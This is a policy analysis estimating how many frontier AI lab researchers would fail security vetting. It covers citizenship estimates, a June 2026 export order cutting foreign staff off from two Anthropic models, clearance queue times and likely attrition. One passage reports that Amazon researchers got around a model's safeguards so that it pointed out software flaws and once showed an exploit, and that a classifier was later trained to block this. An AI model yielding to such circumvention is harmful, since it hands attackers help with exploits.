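The evidence from individual companies is mixed. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers for a new "superintelligence" laboratory, and half the people on a leaked list of its members came from China, according to La Nación. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the share among US-based conference authors. The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and management staff, who may be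 more likely to be American. Even so, a company's research staff may well be less international than the conference authors.

Neither list gives anyone's citizenship, which can't be reliably guessed from a birthplace or a surname. Kraus notes that "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had eight authors, six of them born outside the United States. This shows how much American AI owes to immigration, but it is almost no help in estimating how many of the six could hold a clearance today, which depends on when they came, whether they applied for citizenship, and what has happened since.

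### From origin to citizenship

To get from origin to citizenship you need two numbers: the share of research staff who came from abroad, *F*, and the share of those people who have since become citizens, *n*. The non-citizen share is then

*F* × (1 − *n*).

The conference counts suggest that *F* is about two-thirds. Kraus adds that roughly 70 per cent of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born outside the United States, and that non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields. The doctorate figure is the only one so far that measures citizenship, and it does so only at graduation.

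The GPT-5 list suggests a lower figure. Suppose that 15 per cent of a company's researchers came from China, instead of the 35 per cent among authors, and that the remaining 85 per cent were Americans and other foreigners in the same 35 to 30 ratio as among authors. Then about 39 per cent would come from other foreign countries, and *F* would be 15 + 39 = 54 per cent. A range of 50 to 70 per cent covers all of this evidence, and 60 is a reasonable middle.

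The second number, *n*, is harder to estimate. Foreign researchers can become citizens only if they stay, and most do stay. CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work* reports that about 90 per cent of international students who earn AI doctorates in the United States remain in the short term, and more than 80 per cent remain for at least five years. Those rates come from CSET's data on the careers of 2,000 recent AI doctorate holders. For Chinese graduates the five-year figure is 91 per cent, according to a Foreign Policy passage that CSET reproduces. The rate across science and engineering is lower. CSET found that about 77 per cent of some 178,000 international students who earned such doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017.

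Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked at a US institution. In 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies.

Foreign graduates who stay in the United States still have to become citizens. They first need a green card, and then normally five years as a permanent resident, or three if married to an American. If the green card takes three years after the doctorate, citizenship takes about eight, so a student who graduated in 2019 and stayed without a break would be eligible around 2027. Some people are quicker because they apply for the green card while still studying. Indian and Chinese applicants are often much slower, because the law limits how many green cards each country's nationals can get in a year, and Kraus notes that they can wait for years. Between a third and a half of US-based conference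 authors probably come from those two countries.

Not everyone who could become a citizen wants to. In a survey cited in CSET's study of the 217, about 74 per cent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes said they planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when eligible. This overstates how many will eventually become citizens because some will stop at the green card, but it also understates it because those who intend to settle are more likely to stay. China and India don't allow dual citizenship, so researchers from either country have to give up their nationality to become American citizens.

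Suppose, then, that nobody becomes a citizen in the first eight years after the doctorate and that 74 per cent have done so after that. Suppose also that a company's researchers are spread evenly over the years since their doctorates, from this summer's graduates to those who finished *T* years ago. The share who have naturalised is

*n* = 0.74 × (*T* − 8) / *T*.

With *T* = 15, this gives 0.74 × 7/15, or about 35 per cent. The table combines it with the range for *F*.

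| | Older team, fewer from abroad | Middle case | Younger team, more from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came from abroad (*F*) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Years since doctorate (*T*) | 0 to 25 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 10 |
| Of those from abroad, now citizens (*n*) | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| **Non-citizens, as a share of all researchers** | **25%** | **39%** | **60%** |
| Naturalised citizens, as a share of all researchers | 25% | 21% | 10% |

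At a company with 1,000 researchers, between 250 and 600 could not normally hold a clearance, with perhaps 390 in the middle case. Nobody knows the average experience of research staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are widely thought to be young, which would put them towards the right of the table.

The result is quite sensitive to the wait for citizenship. If it took 12 years after the doctorate instead of eight, the non-citizen share in the middle case would rise from 39 to 51 per cent, a bigger change than raising *F* from 60 to 70 per cent would make. A team with many Indian and Chinese researchers could easily face the longer wait. The method also ignores people without doctorates, and those who came with a foreign doctorate and began their wait only when they arrived. Leaving out the second group makes the estimate too low, because a researcher hired from Paris last year is a non-citizen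 however long ago she graduated.

An order about foreign persons would affect fewer people than a clearance rule, because it exempts green card holders. In the middle case, if the 74 per cent who want to settle get green cards three years after the doctorate, about 15 per cent of all researchers would be permanent residents and about 24 per cent foreign persons. The 24 per cent is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone else stays on temporary visas indefinitely. The usual work visa, the H-1B, runs out after six years unless a green card application is under way.

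### Citizens whom an adjudicator might refuse

Some citizens would also fail the vetting or wait a long time for an answer. Naturalised citizens, about a fifth of researchers in the middle case, are the most exposed because many have parents or siblings abroad. Much depends on which country those relatives live in. Among US-based conference authors with a foreign first degree, more than half took it in China, according to The Economist's figures, so family ties to a country that makes clearance harder to get are common in this field.

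Dual citizenship is less of an obstacle to clearance than it might seem. Naturalised citizens from China and India have normally lost their old nationality, so dual citizens come mainly from countries such as Britain, France and Canada, whose governments concern adjudicators less.

Citizens by birth can also have foreign ties. Someone from Ohio whose husband talks to his parents in Chengdu every week would face some of the same questions as Vera. AI researchers also have many professional contacts that can raise concerns. CSET found that the leading US-based researchers, whatever their origin, collaborated with researchers from China more often than with those from any other country. Foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers collaborated internationally at a rate of 50 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the others. An adjudicator would probably not refuse many people over co-authors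 they met twice at conferences, but a long collaboration with a Chinese university laboratory would need more explanation.

The number who would be refused is the weakest part of any estimate. There seems to be no published refusal rate for AI researchers, or for naturalised citizens with close family in China. The overall refusal rate for clearances would be a bad substitute, because most applicants are service members, officials and defence contractors, who have far fewer foreign relatives than AI researchers do. The rate also leaves out people who withdraw after seeing the questionnaire, and employers have little reason to sponsor anyone they expect to fail.

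Appeal decisions, like the one in favour of the applicant with Afghan ties, don't give a denial rate either. Hearings happen only when officials object and the applicant contests the objection, so the cases leave out people whom officials approved without trouble and people who gave up. The share of appeals that applicants won would reflect only how strong the contested cases were.

In the middle case, 21 per cent of researchers are naturalised citizens. If adjudicators refused one in ten of them, the share of researchers without a clearance would rise from 39 per cent to about 41. If they refused half, it would reach about 50. A refusal rate of half seems too high for a group that includes people from Britain and Canada, though perhaps not for those with parents in China and few ties in America. On the older team, where a quarter of researchers are naturalised citizens, the same refusal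 rates would add between 2.5 and 12.5 points to the 25 per cent who are non-citizens, and on the younger team between one and five points to the 60 per cent.

A long-established laboratory might therefore conclude from its staff's citizenship that it would lose few people to a clearance rule, and then lose senior people under Guideline B, the foreign influence test. These would tend to be researchers who came as students twenty years ago, became citizens and now run teams. A younger company would lose more people, but it could identify most of them from its hiring records before anyone applied for a clearance.

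## What happened when foreign staff lost access to a frontier model in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Those 18 days are the closest thing to a test of excluding researchers by nationality, but there seems to be no public record of how many employees lost access, what work stopped or whether anyone resigned. The episode is therefore better evidence of how such a rule could be imposed than of how many researchers a lasting one would drive away.

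### The letter

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defence against cyberattacks.

On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Just Security explains that the company now needed a licence to export either model anywhere or to release it to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports that executives had less than 90 minutes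 to remove the models. Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties if the company refused, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

The government used existing export powers, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as their first known use against a particular frontier model. Because of the deemed-export rule, a letter about a product also covered the company's own engineers.

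Anthropic said it disabled the models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". That was true of its customers, but an employer knows from its hiring paperwork who is a citizen and who is on a visa, so Anthropic could have let its American staff keep using the models. According to Just Security, it blocked its foreign-person employees, but Anthropic did not say in either statement whether the Americans kept their access.

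Accounts of the letter also differ on which employees it covered. Just Security uses the export-law term "foreign person", which excludes green card holders and refugees. Anthropic wrote "foreign national", and The State of AI took this to mean any employee who wasn't a US citizen. On the middle estimate for research staff, a team of 1,000 would include about 240 foreign persons and 390 non-citizens, so about 150 people's access to the model could depend on the wording. The letter more likely covered only foreign persons, because the government was using export law.

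### Why officials acted

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models (Reuters, in Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The narrower, immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to point out software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

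Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. It tested other models, some of them much weaker, and reported that they could find the same flaws. It said the government had at first given it only spoken evidence. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a process set out in law.

Officials described the dispute differently. The State of AI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had told Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. It also cites an Axios report that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to hold back the release.

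Both explanations concern people outside the company. Lutnick's worry about foreign military intelligence could in principle extend to an employee who worked for a foreign service, but the published accounts of the letter don't mention such a suspicion. The order applied to both a German safety researcher in San Francisco and a customer in Shanghai because neither was American. Officials did not assess the researcher's loyalty or check any of her colleagues.

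### What the staff lost

Anthropic has said very little about its foreign staff. Its 12 June statement mentions them once, in a clause about whom the order covered, and its longer 30 June account doesn't mention them. Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* noted that the company had not commented on their internal access, then guessed who might be affected from executives' origins, which are a poor guide to citizenship.

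Any figure for the number of people affected is a guess. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, which put Anthropic's staff at about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If 24 per cent of them were foreign persons, as in the middle estimate for researchers, about 1,300 people would have lost access. If the order covered all non-citizens, about 2,100 would have. But the company probably had fewer staff in June, and its American sales and legal teams may include a smaller share of foreigners than its research teams.

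Counting staff abroad, however, raises the number. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, and Anthropic had planned to triple its international workforce in 2025 and hire more than 100 people in Dublin, London and Zurich, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Most people in those offices are presumably not American, so the order would have cut them off.

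The only official number that bears on the question is a count of visa approvals. The government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that this isn't a count of current staff. Some of the 219 may have left or got green cards, and the figure leaves out people on other visas and everyone abroad. Still, 219 is only about 4 per cent of 5,300, which is a reason to doubt the higher guesses. Anywhere from a few hundred to 2,000 seems possible.

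Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes many Anthropic employees as foreign nationals, also without a number.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a foreign engineer who used Fable 5 to write code could go back to the older model. Someone whose job was to study or improve Fable 5 had no substitute. The order may also have affected people who never used either restricted model directly. National Law Review warned companies that a foreign employee can cause a deemed export by using an internal tool or automated agent that passes requests to a controlled model. To comply fully, a developer would have to find every such tool and cut off the affected staff's access to it.

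Some work on Fable 5 continued during the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, to stop the technique that the Amazon researchers had found. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. So the company could still make urgent repairs to a model that many of its staff weren't allowed to use. It hasn't said who did the work, or whether the missing staff slowed it down. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, so it may have had enough Americans and green card holders to manage.

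The best evidence of the mood inside the company comes from a New York Times report relayed by NDTV. Managers' explanations changed several times in the first week. Some employees heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, and others that someone had found a serious security flaw. Employees asked one another what to tell clients and whether the company could still go public that year. One wrote, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

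The messages NDTV quotes are about customers, the government's reasons and the company's survival, and in none of them does a foreign employee complain about losing access. Journalists chose which messages to print, so this doesn't prove that foreign staff were calm, but it suggests that many people in the company saw the order as an attack on Anthropic.

They had some reason to. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on certain military uses. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Two days after the export order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to throw the company out, according to Fortune (2026). If a foreign researcher had resigned that month, it would have been hard to tell whether she was leaving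 because of her own treatment or her employer's fight with the government.

### How the ban ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became one of the main officials in the talks, according to Insurance Journal (2026). More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

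On 26 June officials allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Those organisations presumably still had to keep it from their own foreign employees, because the general controls remained in force. The Commerce Department lifted those controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

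When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, share information about safeguards and misuse, set up joint research teams and work towards a common security standard for the industry. None of these promises concerned whom the company employs or how it checks its staff. The government did not ask for the foreign staff to be vetted, either when it shut them out or when it let them back in.

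### The ban that officials had considered

The letter alarmed other developers partly because restricting foreign staff wasn't a new idea. Administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, according to a report by The Information that Just Security summarises. Companies objected, and the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June did not include the idea.

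The government's actions that month were inconsistent. The executive order left the ban out. A few days later, a presidential memorandum offered AI companies help with vetting their staff, which would make little sense if officials intended to exclude foreign employees. A week after the memorandum, the letter to Anthropic in effect imposed the discarded ban on one company.

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to The State of AI, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said OpenAI was still trying to work out what the action meant for everyone else. Kwon was reassuring worried staff, so he had good reason to stress how hard the company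 had fought. But OpenAI probably would not have argued the point with officials unless it thought a crackdown was possible.

Just Security's summary leaves open whether the ban would have covered green card holders and whether companies could have applied for exceptions.

Semafor argued that if the June directive became general policy, frontier AI would be unprofitable to develop and perhaps illegal, given how many foreigners work on it. The claim about legality goes too far, because a company could apply for licences, and in the middle case about three-quarters of its researchers would be citizens, green card holders or otherwise exempt. The claim about profit is stronger, but mainly because of foreign customers. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. A rule that covered only employees would not affect those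 sales.

### After June

The White House then asked OpenAI to release its next model only to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. Approving customers is closer to vetting than the Anthropic order was, although the government judges organisations rather than the individuals who work for them.

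Just Security pointed out in July that the settlement covered only Anthropic's two models, so the government could restrict a future model from any company in the same way. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar controls could return and harm its reputation with employees and others, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

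The prospectus also contains a warning about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong, and Hindustan Times notes that the filing isn't evidence of any such action. But immigration rules could exclude foreign researchers without mentioning AI models. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that many workers must go through to get a green card. It has also proposed ending the 60-day period in which foreign workers can stay in the country after losing a job. Measures like these could cause an AI company to lose people whom no security official had objected to.

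### Why a lasting rule would be different

The ban lasted eighteen days, which is too short to measure resignations, because few people can find a new job in twelve weekdays. Staff also had reason to think it would end soon. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding from the first evening, and an administration official told Axios it might last a few weeks, according to The State of AI. Moving to another American developer would have offered little protection, because the government could have sent the same letter there.

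Any departures would also have been hard to see from outside. Suppose 1,000 foreign employees lost access, and a tenth of them would leave in an ordinary year. About five would then resign in any 18 days. If the ban had doubled that rate, Anthropic might have noticed the five extra resignations, but a newspaper probably wouldn't have. The lack of reported departures is therefore consistent with anything from no effect to quite a large one.

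A permanent rule would harm each person it excluded more than the June restriction did. In June a foreign researcher lost access to two models but could still use older ones and presumably work on future ones. If the rule applied to every new frontier model, she could never work on the company's main product. Some researchers would accept a different job at the same firm, but the people a developer most wants to keep would probably be the least willing.

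A vetting rule for access to model weights might also apply to fewer people. The June order covered anyone who used the models, even through a chat window, which doesn't give the user a copy of the weights. The vetting rule would cover only people who can read, copy or move the weights. It would also give foreign staff a chance to be approved, while in June individual foreign employees could regain access only with a government licence. Neither Anthropic nor Just Security mentions such a licence for any employee.

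The June ban was also unusually disruptive for Anthropic. By the company's count, it removed Fable 5 from a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and customers, security experts and Anthropic all pressed for the model's return. A rule that applied only to employees would not disrupt customers at first, so fewer people would complain and the government could leave it in place for years.

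## How long would clearances take, and would AI staff lengthen the queue?

A company employee who applies for a Top Secret clearance now waits about eight months on average, and one with close family abroad could wait a year or more. A few thousand AI researchers would add only days to the government's general queue. If they all applied at once, they might add a month or more to the queue for Top Secret cases.

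### The latest figures

DCSA, the agency that handles clearances for industry, carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. AI staff would therefore most likely join DCSA's queue. In September 2026 DCSA gave contractors its latest average clearance times for company employees, as reported by ClearanceJobs.

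| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation (the application) | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication (the decision) | 117 days | 126 days |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** |

These averages cover every case. Until this year, officials usually left out the slowest tenth, a method Congress set in 2004, so older figures understate the average wait. With the slowest tenth left out, company staff waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one in the last quarter of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

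Government-wide figures are lower, partly because they include many military recruits, most of whom are presumably too young to have complicated histories. They are still the best guide to the trend. The next table comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform. The table's times exclude the slowest 10% of cases, and its two categories include some other sensitive posts.

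| | Jul–Sep 2024 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret level | 183 days | 220 days | 148 days | 146 days (projected) |
| Secret level | 96 days | 109 days | 85 days | 82 days (projected) |
| DCSA investigations pending | 259,000 | 162,000 | 101,000 | 121,000 |

Czyz (2026), a GAO director, testified to Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that waits for Top Secret clearances had been growing since 2022. They kept growing for a while after the queue began to shrink, probably because DCSA was finishing its oldest cases, which raise the average wait only when they close. The queue is now short by historical standards. Around 2020 DCSA called 205,000 pending cases its "steady state", after Top Secret investigations had at one point averaged 411 days, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Background Investigations*.

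However, GAO checked 42 official statistics on clearance times from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. Most of the errors came from DCSA, which dropped the slowest tenth of cases at each stage instead of once overall. This made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. DCSA corrected the method from October 2024, so part of the rise in reported waits after that date may be due to the correction.

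The newer figures don't always agree either. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) showed Top Secret investigations down to 57 days by the end of March 2026, but the next report gives 90 days for the same quarter. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) lists over 152,000 pending cases in its latest count, while the main report lists 121,000. The larger figure may include follow-up work on people who already hold clearances.

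Officials publish averages but no breakdown of the slowest cases. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, complains about this in ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). The latest council report allows a rough estimate, because it gives investigation times both with and without the slowest tenth. If *A* is the average for all cases and *F* the average for the fastest 90 per cent, the average for the slowest tenth is

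(*A* − 0.9*F*) / 0.1.

Top Secret investigations averaged 82 days overall and 67 days for the fastest 90%, so the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days. Rounding in the published averages could shift this by about ten days. Adding three weeks for the application and an ordinary 126-day adjudication brings the total to about a year. It could be longer, because a case that is hard to investigate is probably also hard to decide.

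### Where the time goes

The form takes up the first few weeks. DCSA returns about 3 per cent of applications for faults such as missing fingerprints or incomplete answers, and correcting each one takes 12.5 days on average. GAO found that the official measure left out up to 15 days that applicants spent completing and correcting the form. A researcher who has studied in three countries has more to enter and so more chances to make a mistake.

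Foreign ties matter more once the investigation starts. Henderson lists "foreign involvement", along with debts, crime and drugs, among the things that can make a case take dramatically longer than average. An investigator can confirm an address in Oakland by searching records and talking to a neighbour. But Vera, the invented applicant, grew up in Novosibirsk, where the investigator can't expect officials to help and can hardly visit her mother. He would have to find people now in the United States who knew her there. Her trips home raise further questions about whom she met. A colleague who did his doctorate in Cambridge also has a gap in his American records, but British records are much easier to check.

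Adjudication is now the longest stage, partly because DCSA sped up investigations and finished files reached adjudicators faster than they could decide them. NISPPAC (2026), the committee where officials and contractors discuss clearance problems, heard in March of a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases. DCSA responded by quickly closing new cases that raised no issues. That should reduce the average wait, but it wouldn't help Vera, whose file raises several issues.

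If officials object to an applicant, they explain why in a formal letter called a Statement of Reasons. Government lawyers review the letter first, usually within 45 days. They reviewed 1,024 in a year and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong. The applicant can then reply or ask for a hearing, which takes more time. The head of the office that does these reviews told the committee that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. For most applicants, then, the main burden is the wait. But the 98 per cent figure includes people who had already passed once, and it is a poor guide to the chances of naturalised citizens with parents in China.

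A company that wanted its cleared staff to handle classified material would also need accredited rooms. Industry members told the committee that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, longer than the clearances themselves.

### What the reforms have delivered

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform the government began in 2018 to get people into their jobs sooner, has almost ended the repeat investigations that staff used to face every few years. The council counted 7,716 of them in the first quarter of 2025 and 73 in the second quarter of 2026. Continuous vetting has replaced them, but its automated checks also create work. Czyz reports that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in 2023 to more than 100,000 by spring 2025. In spring 2026 the number of alerts waiting for a fuller investigation tripled, from 9,000 to 27,000, and the council gives this as a main reason the queue is growing again.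 Every person the government clears adds to the later workload, and AI researchers who travel and work with foreign colleagues could add more than most.

The government has struggled to replace its case-handling software. The Pentagon began the new system in 2016, after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. It was due in 2019. By 2024 the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on it and on the old systems it was meant to replace, and had paused the project. The Pentagon expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Officials now aim to finish the system by September 2027, on a schedule that GAO considers unreliable. The wider reform, once due in 2026, has slipped to 2028. The 45 agencies and 626 contractors that GAO surveyed were lukewarm about the results, according to Doubleday's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors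 so far*.

DCSA is also trying AI. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, is bold, but the official quoted in the article describes software that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes them up to a human. Three months later, the average Top Secret investigation for company staff still took 97 days.

Preliminary decisions have probably helped employers most, because someone who passes basic checks can start work while the full investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of people don't have to wait for a final decision, and that a preliminary one for the most sensitive posts took 24 days in spring 2026. These figures cover only some agencies and include many low-risk jobs, such as a wave of new posts at the Department of Agriculture. A preliminary decision also depends on a clean form, and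 Vera's would show all her ties to Russia. An AI company would need to know what share of applicants like its own get interim clearances, and Henderson points out that DCSA could publish this for contractors.

Cleared staff can now move easily between employers, at least inside the Pentagon's system, because DCSA accepts an earlier clearance within two days. A researcher who went from one developer's defence contract to another's would therefore wait eight months only once. However, ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert about someone can halt their move to a new contract, and that companies have no reliable timeline for when DCSA will settle it.

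### What 5,000 AI staff would add

Suppose the government decided to clear 5,000 people at frontier developers. If all were researchers, only about 3,000 would be citizens on the middle estimate. But officials might agree to vet the rest too, so 5,000 is the safer number for testing whether AI staff would lengthen the queue.

DCSA carries out around 2 million investigations a year, according to Czyz, and 5,000 is a quarter of 1 per cent of that. The comparison is too generous, because many of the 2 million must be quick checks. At that rate the agency would finish about 5,500 cases a day and get through its 121,000 pending cases in 22 days, whereas Secret-level investigations take 57 days on average and Top Secret-level ones 82. A rule about queues gives a better estimate. In a steady queue,

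cases finished per day = cases pending / average wait.

Dividing 121,000 by 82 gives about 1,500 cases a day, and dividing it by 57 gives about 2,100. At those rates, 5,000 extra cases would add 2 to 3.5 days of work.

The extra work could be much greater if Top Secret cases have their own investigators. Suppose these investigators handle only a tenth of the cases, or 150 a day, and DCSA can't reassign others to help. Suppose also that AI staff take three times as much work to vet as ordinary applicants because of their foreign relatives and collaborators.

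| Assumptions | Extra work from 5,000 AI cases |
|---|---|
| All investigators share the work | 2 to 3.5 days |
| A tenth of capacity handles Top Secret cases | About a month |
| The same, and each AI case takes three times the work | Just over three months |

The last row is a pessimistic case, and it still adds less than four months to the eight that each applicant would wait anyway. It also assumes that everyone applies on the same day. 5,000 applications spread over a year come to about 14 a day.

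Adjudicators might struggle more. DCSA started a special effort this spring because of a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases, and 5,000 AI files arriving together would nearly triple that backlog. Adjudicators also couldn't close the AI cases quickly. To avoid this, a government could start with the few hundred people who have the most sensitive access.

Some AI staff might not join DCSA's queue. About two dozen other agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, can run their own investigations, so a developer working mainly with one of them might have its staff vetted there instead. Google DeepMind's staff in London would go through developed vetting, the British equivalent, which a separate agency runs. They would not lengthen the American queue, and American processing times can't be used to estimate their wait.

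### Eight months out of how many years?

An eight-month wait matters more to an employer if the person leaves after two years than if she stays for ten. The companies don't publish how long their researchers stay, and some are too new for anyone to have had a long career there. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021. Share grants at technology companies commonly pay out over four years, so two to four years is a reasonable guess for a typical stay.

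| Time at the company | Average Top Secret wait (243 days) | Slow case (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 33% | 50% |
| 3 years | 22% | 33% |
| 4 years | 17% | 25% |

How much of this time is lost depends on what the researcher may do while she waits. If she needs the clearance only to copy model weights or to join one classified project, she can do other useful work. If she needs it for any work on the next model, the company pays her for perhaps a fifth of her stay without getting the work it hired her for. Employers could avoid some of this loss, and a sudden halt to work, by letting current staff keep their access until a decision arrives. But unvetted staff, including any spy among them, would then keep their access for most of a year.

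A company can submit a candidate for clearance once she has accepted its offer, so she could stay in her old job until the decision came. But she would have to commit eight months ahead, and other employers would have that time to change her mind. The council admits that many qualified people have given up on government work "instead of suffering through the vetting experience".

### Going to the front of the queue

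The government could process AI staff first, as it sometimes does for other people. The 2004 intelligence reform law lets presidential candidates submit members of their transition teams for clearance before the election, and asks agencies to finish by the day after the election if they can. The Air Force has also sped up a single step. Its pilot programme cut the time for approving people to see intelligence material by 60 to 80 per cent, which an official said recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time. People need that approval in addition to a clearance, so the pilot doesn't show that anyone could speed up the clearance investigation by as much.

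In 2025 LawAI, a research organisation, studied how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a national emergency. It found that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that a Top Secret one with access to intelligence material can take six months to more than a year. That is far too slow for a crisis that needs people within days. LawAI proposed faster clearance for AI experts, with more interim clearances and more money for investigators, and a reserve corps of experts whom the government would clear in advance.

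The reserve corps is the more useful idea for AI companies because a developer, unlike an emergency planner, usually knows months ahead who will work on its next model. If it could start the checks then, much of the delay would do no harm. But these researchers would not yet need classified information, so Congress or the president would have to change the sponsorship rule before a company could build a pool of cleared people.

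Giving AI staff priority would make other applicants wait longer unless DCSA also got more staff. If DCSA processed 150 Top Secret cases a day and put 5,000 AI cases first, everyone behind them would wait about another month. The military has sent in more requests this year, and other agencies have requested clearances for jobs they call mission-critical. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one group already in the queue. CISA helps defend civilian government networks against hackers and is trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts last year. Delaying those hires to vet AI researchers sooner would weaken one defence against foreign hackers to strengthen another.

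## Would researchers leave for less strict employers?

Some researchers would leave, and most of those would probably go to another American developer. There seems to be no published survey of whether frontier developers' staff would accept intelligence-grade vetting, so nobody can give a firm number. The nearest evidence concerns defence work, migration, and the treatment of scientists of Chinese descent after 2018.

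A developer could lose people in three ways. Some would refuse to answer the questions and resign or withdraw their applications. Others would pass the vetting but leave later because they felt under suspicion. Others would never apply. The company could count the refusals within weeks, but it might attribute a departure two years later to pay. It would never hear of people who didn't apply, such as a student in Beijing who chose to do a doctorate at home instead.

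### People who would refuse

The closest thing to a survey of refusals is a survey about military work. In spring 2020 CSET emailed about 4,000 AI specialists at companies in six American technology hubs, and 160 replied. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) report in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* that 38 per cent felt positive about working on a project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and under a quarter felt negative. The title quotes respondents' reasons for and against such work.

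Only 4 per cent of the people contacted answered, and the researchers warn that those who did not may hold different views. The sample also looks unlike a frontier developer's research team. Of those who gave their citizenship, 81 per cent were American, compared with a middle estimate of about 61 per cent for research staff. Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees.

A bigger problem is that someone can dislike military work without minding vetting. The most common objections were to how the military would use the technology and the harm it might do. A researcher with those objections could still want to stop a foreign state from copying her company's model, and a colleague happy to take a defence contract might refuse to tell an investigator about his cannabis use or love life.

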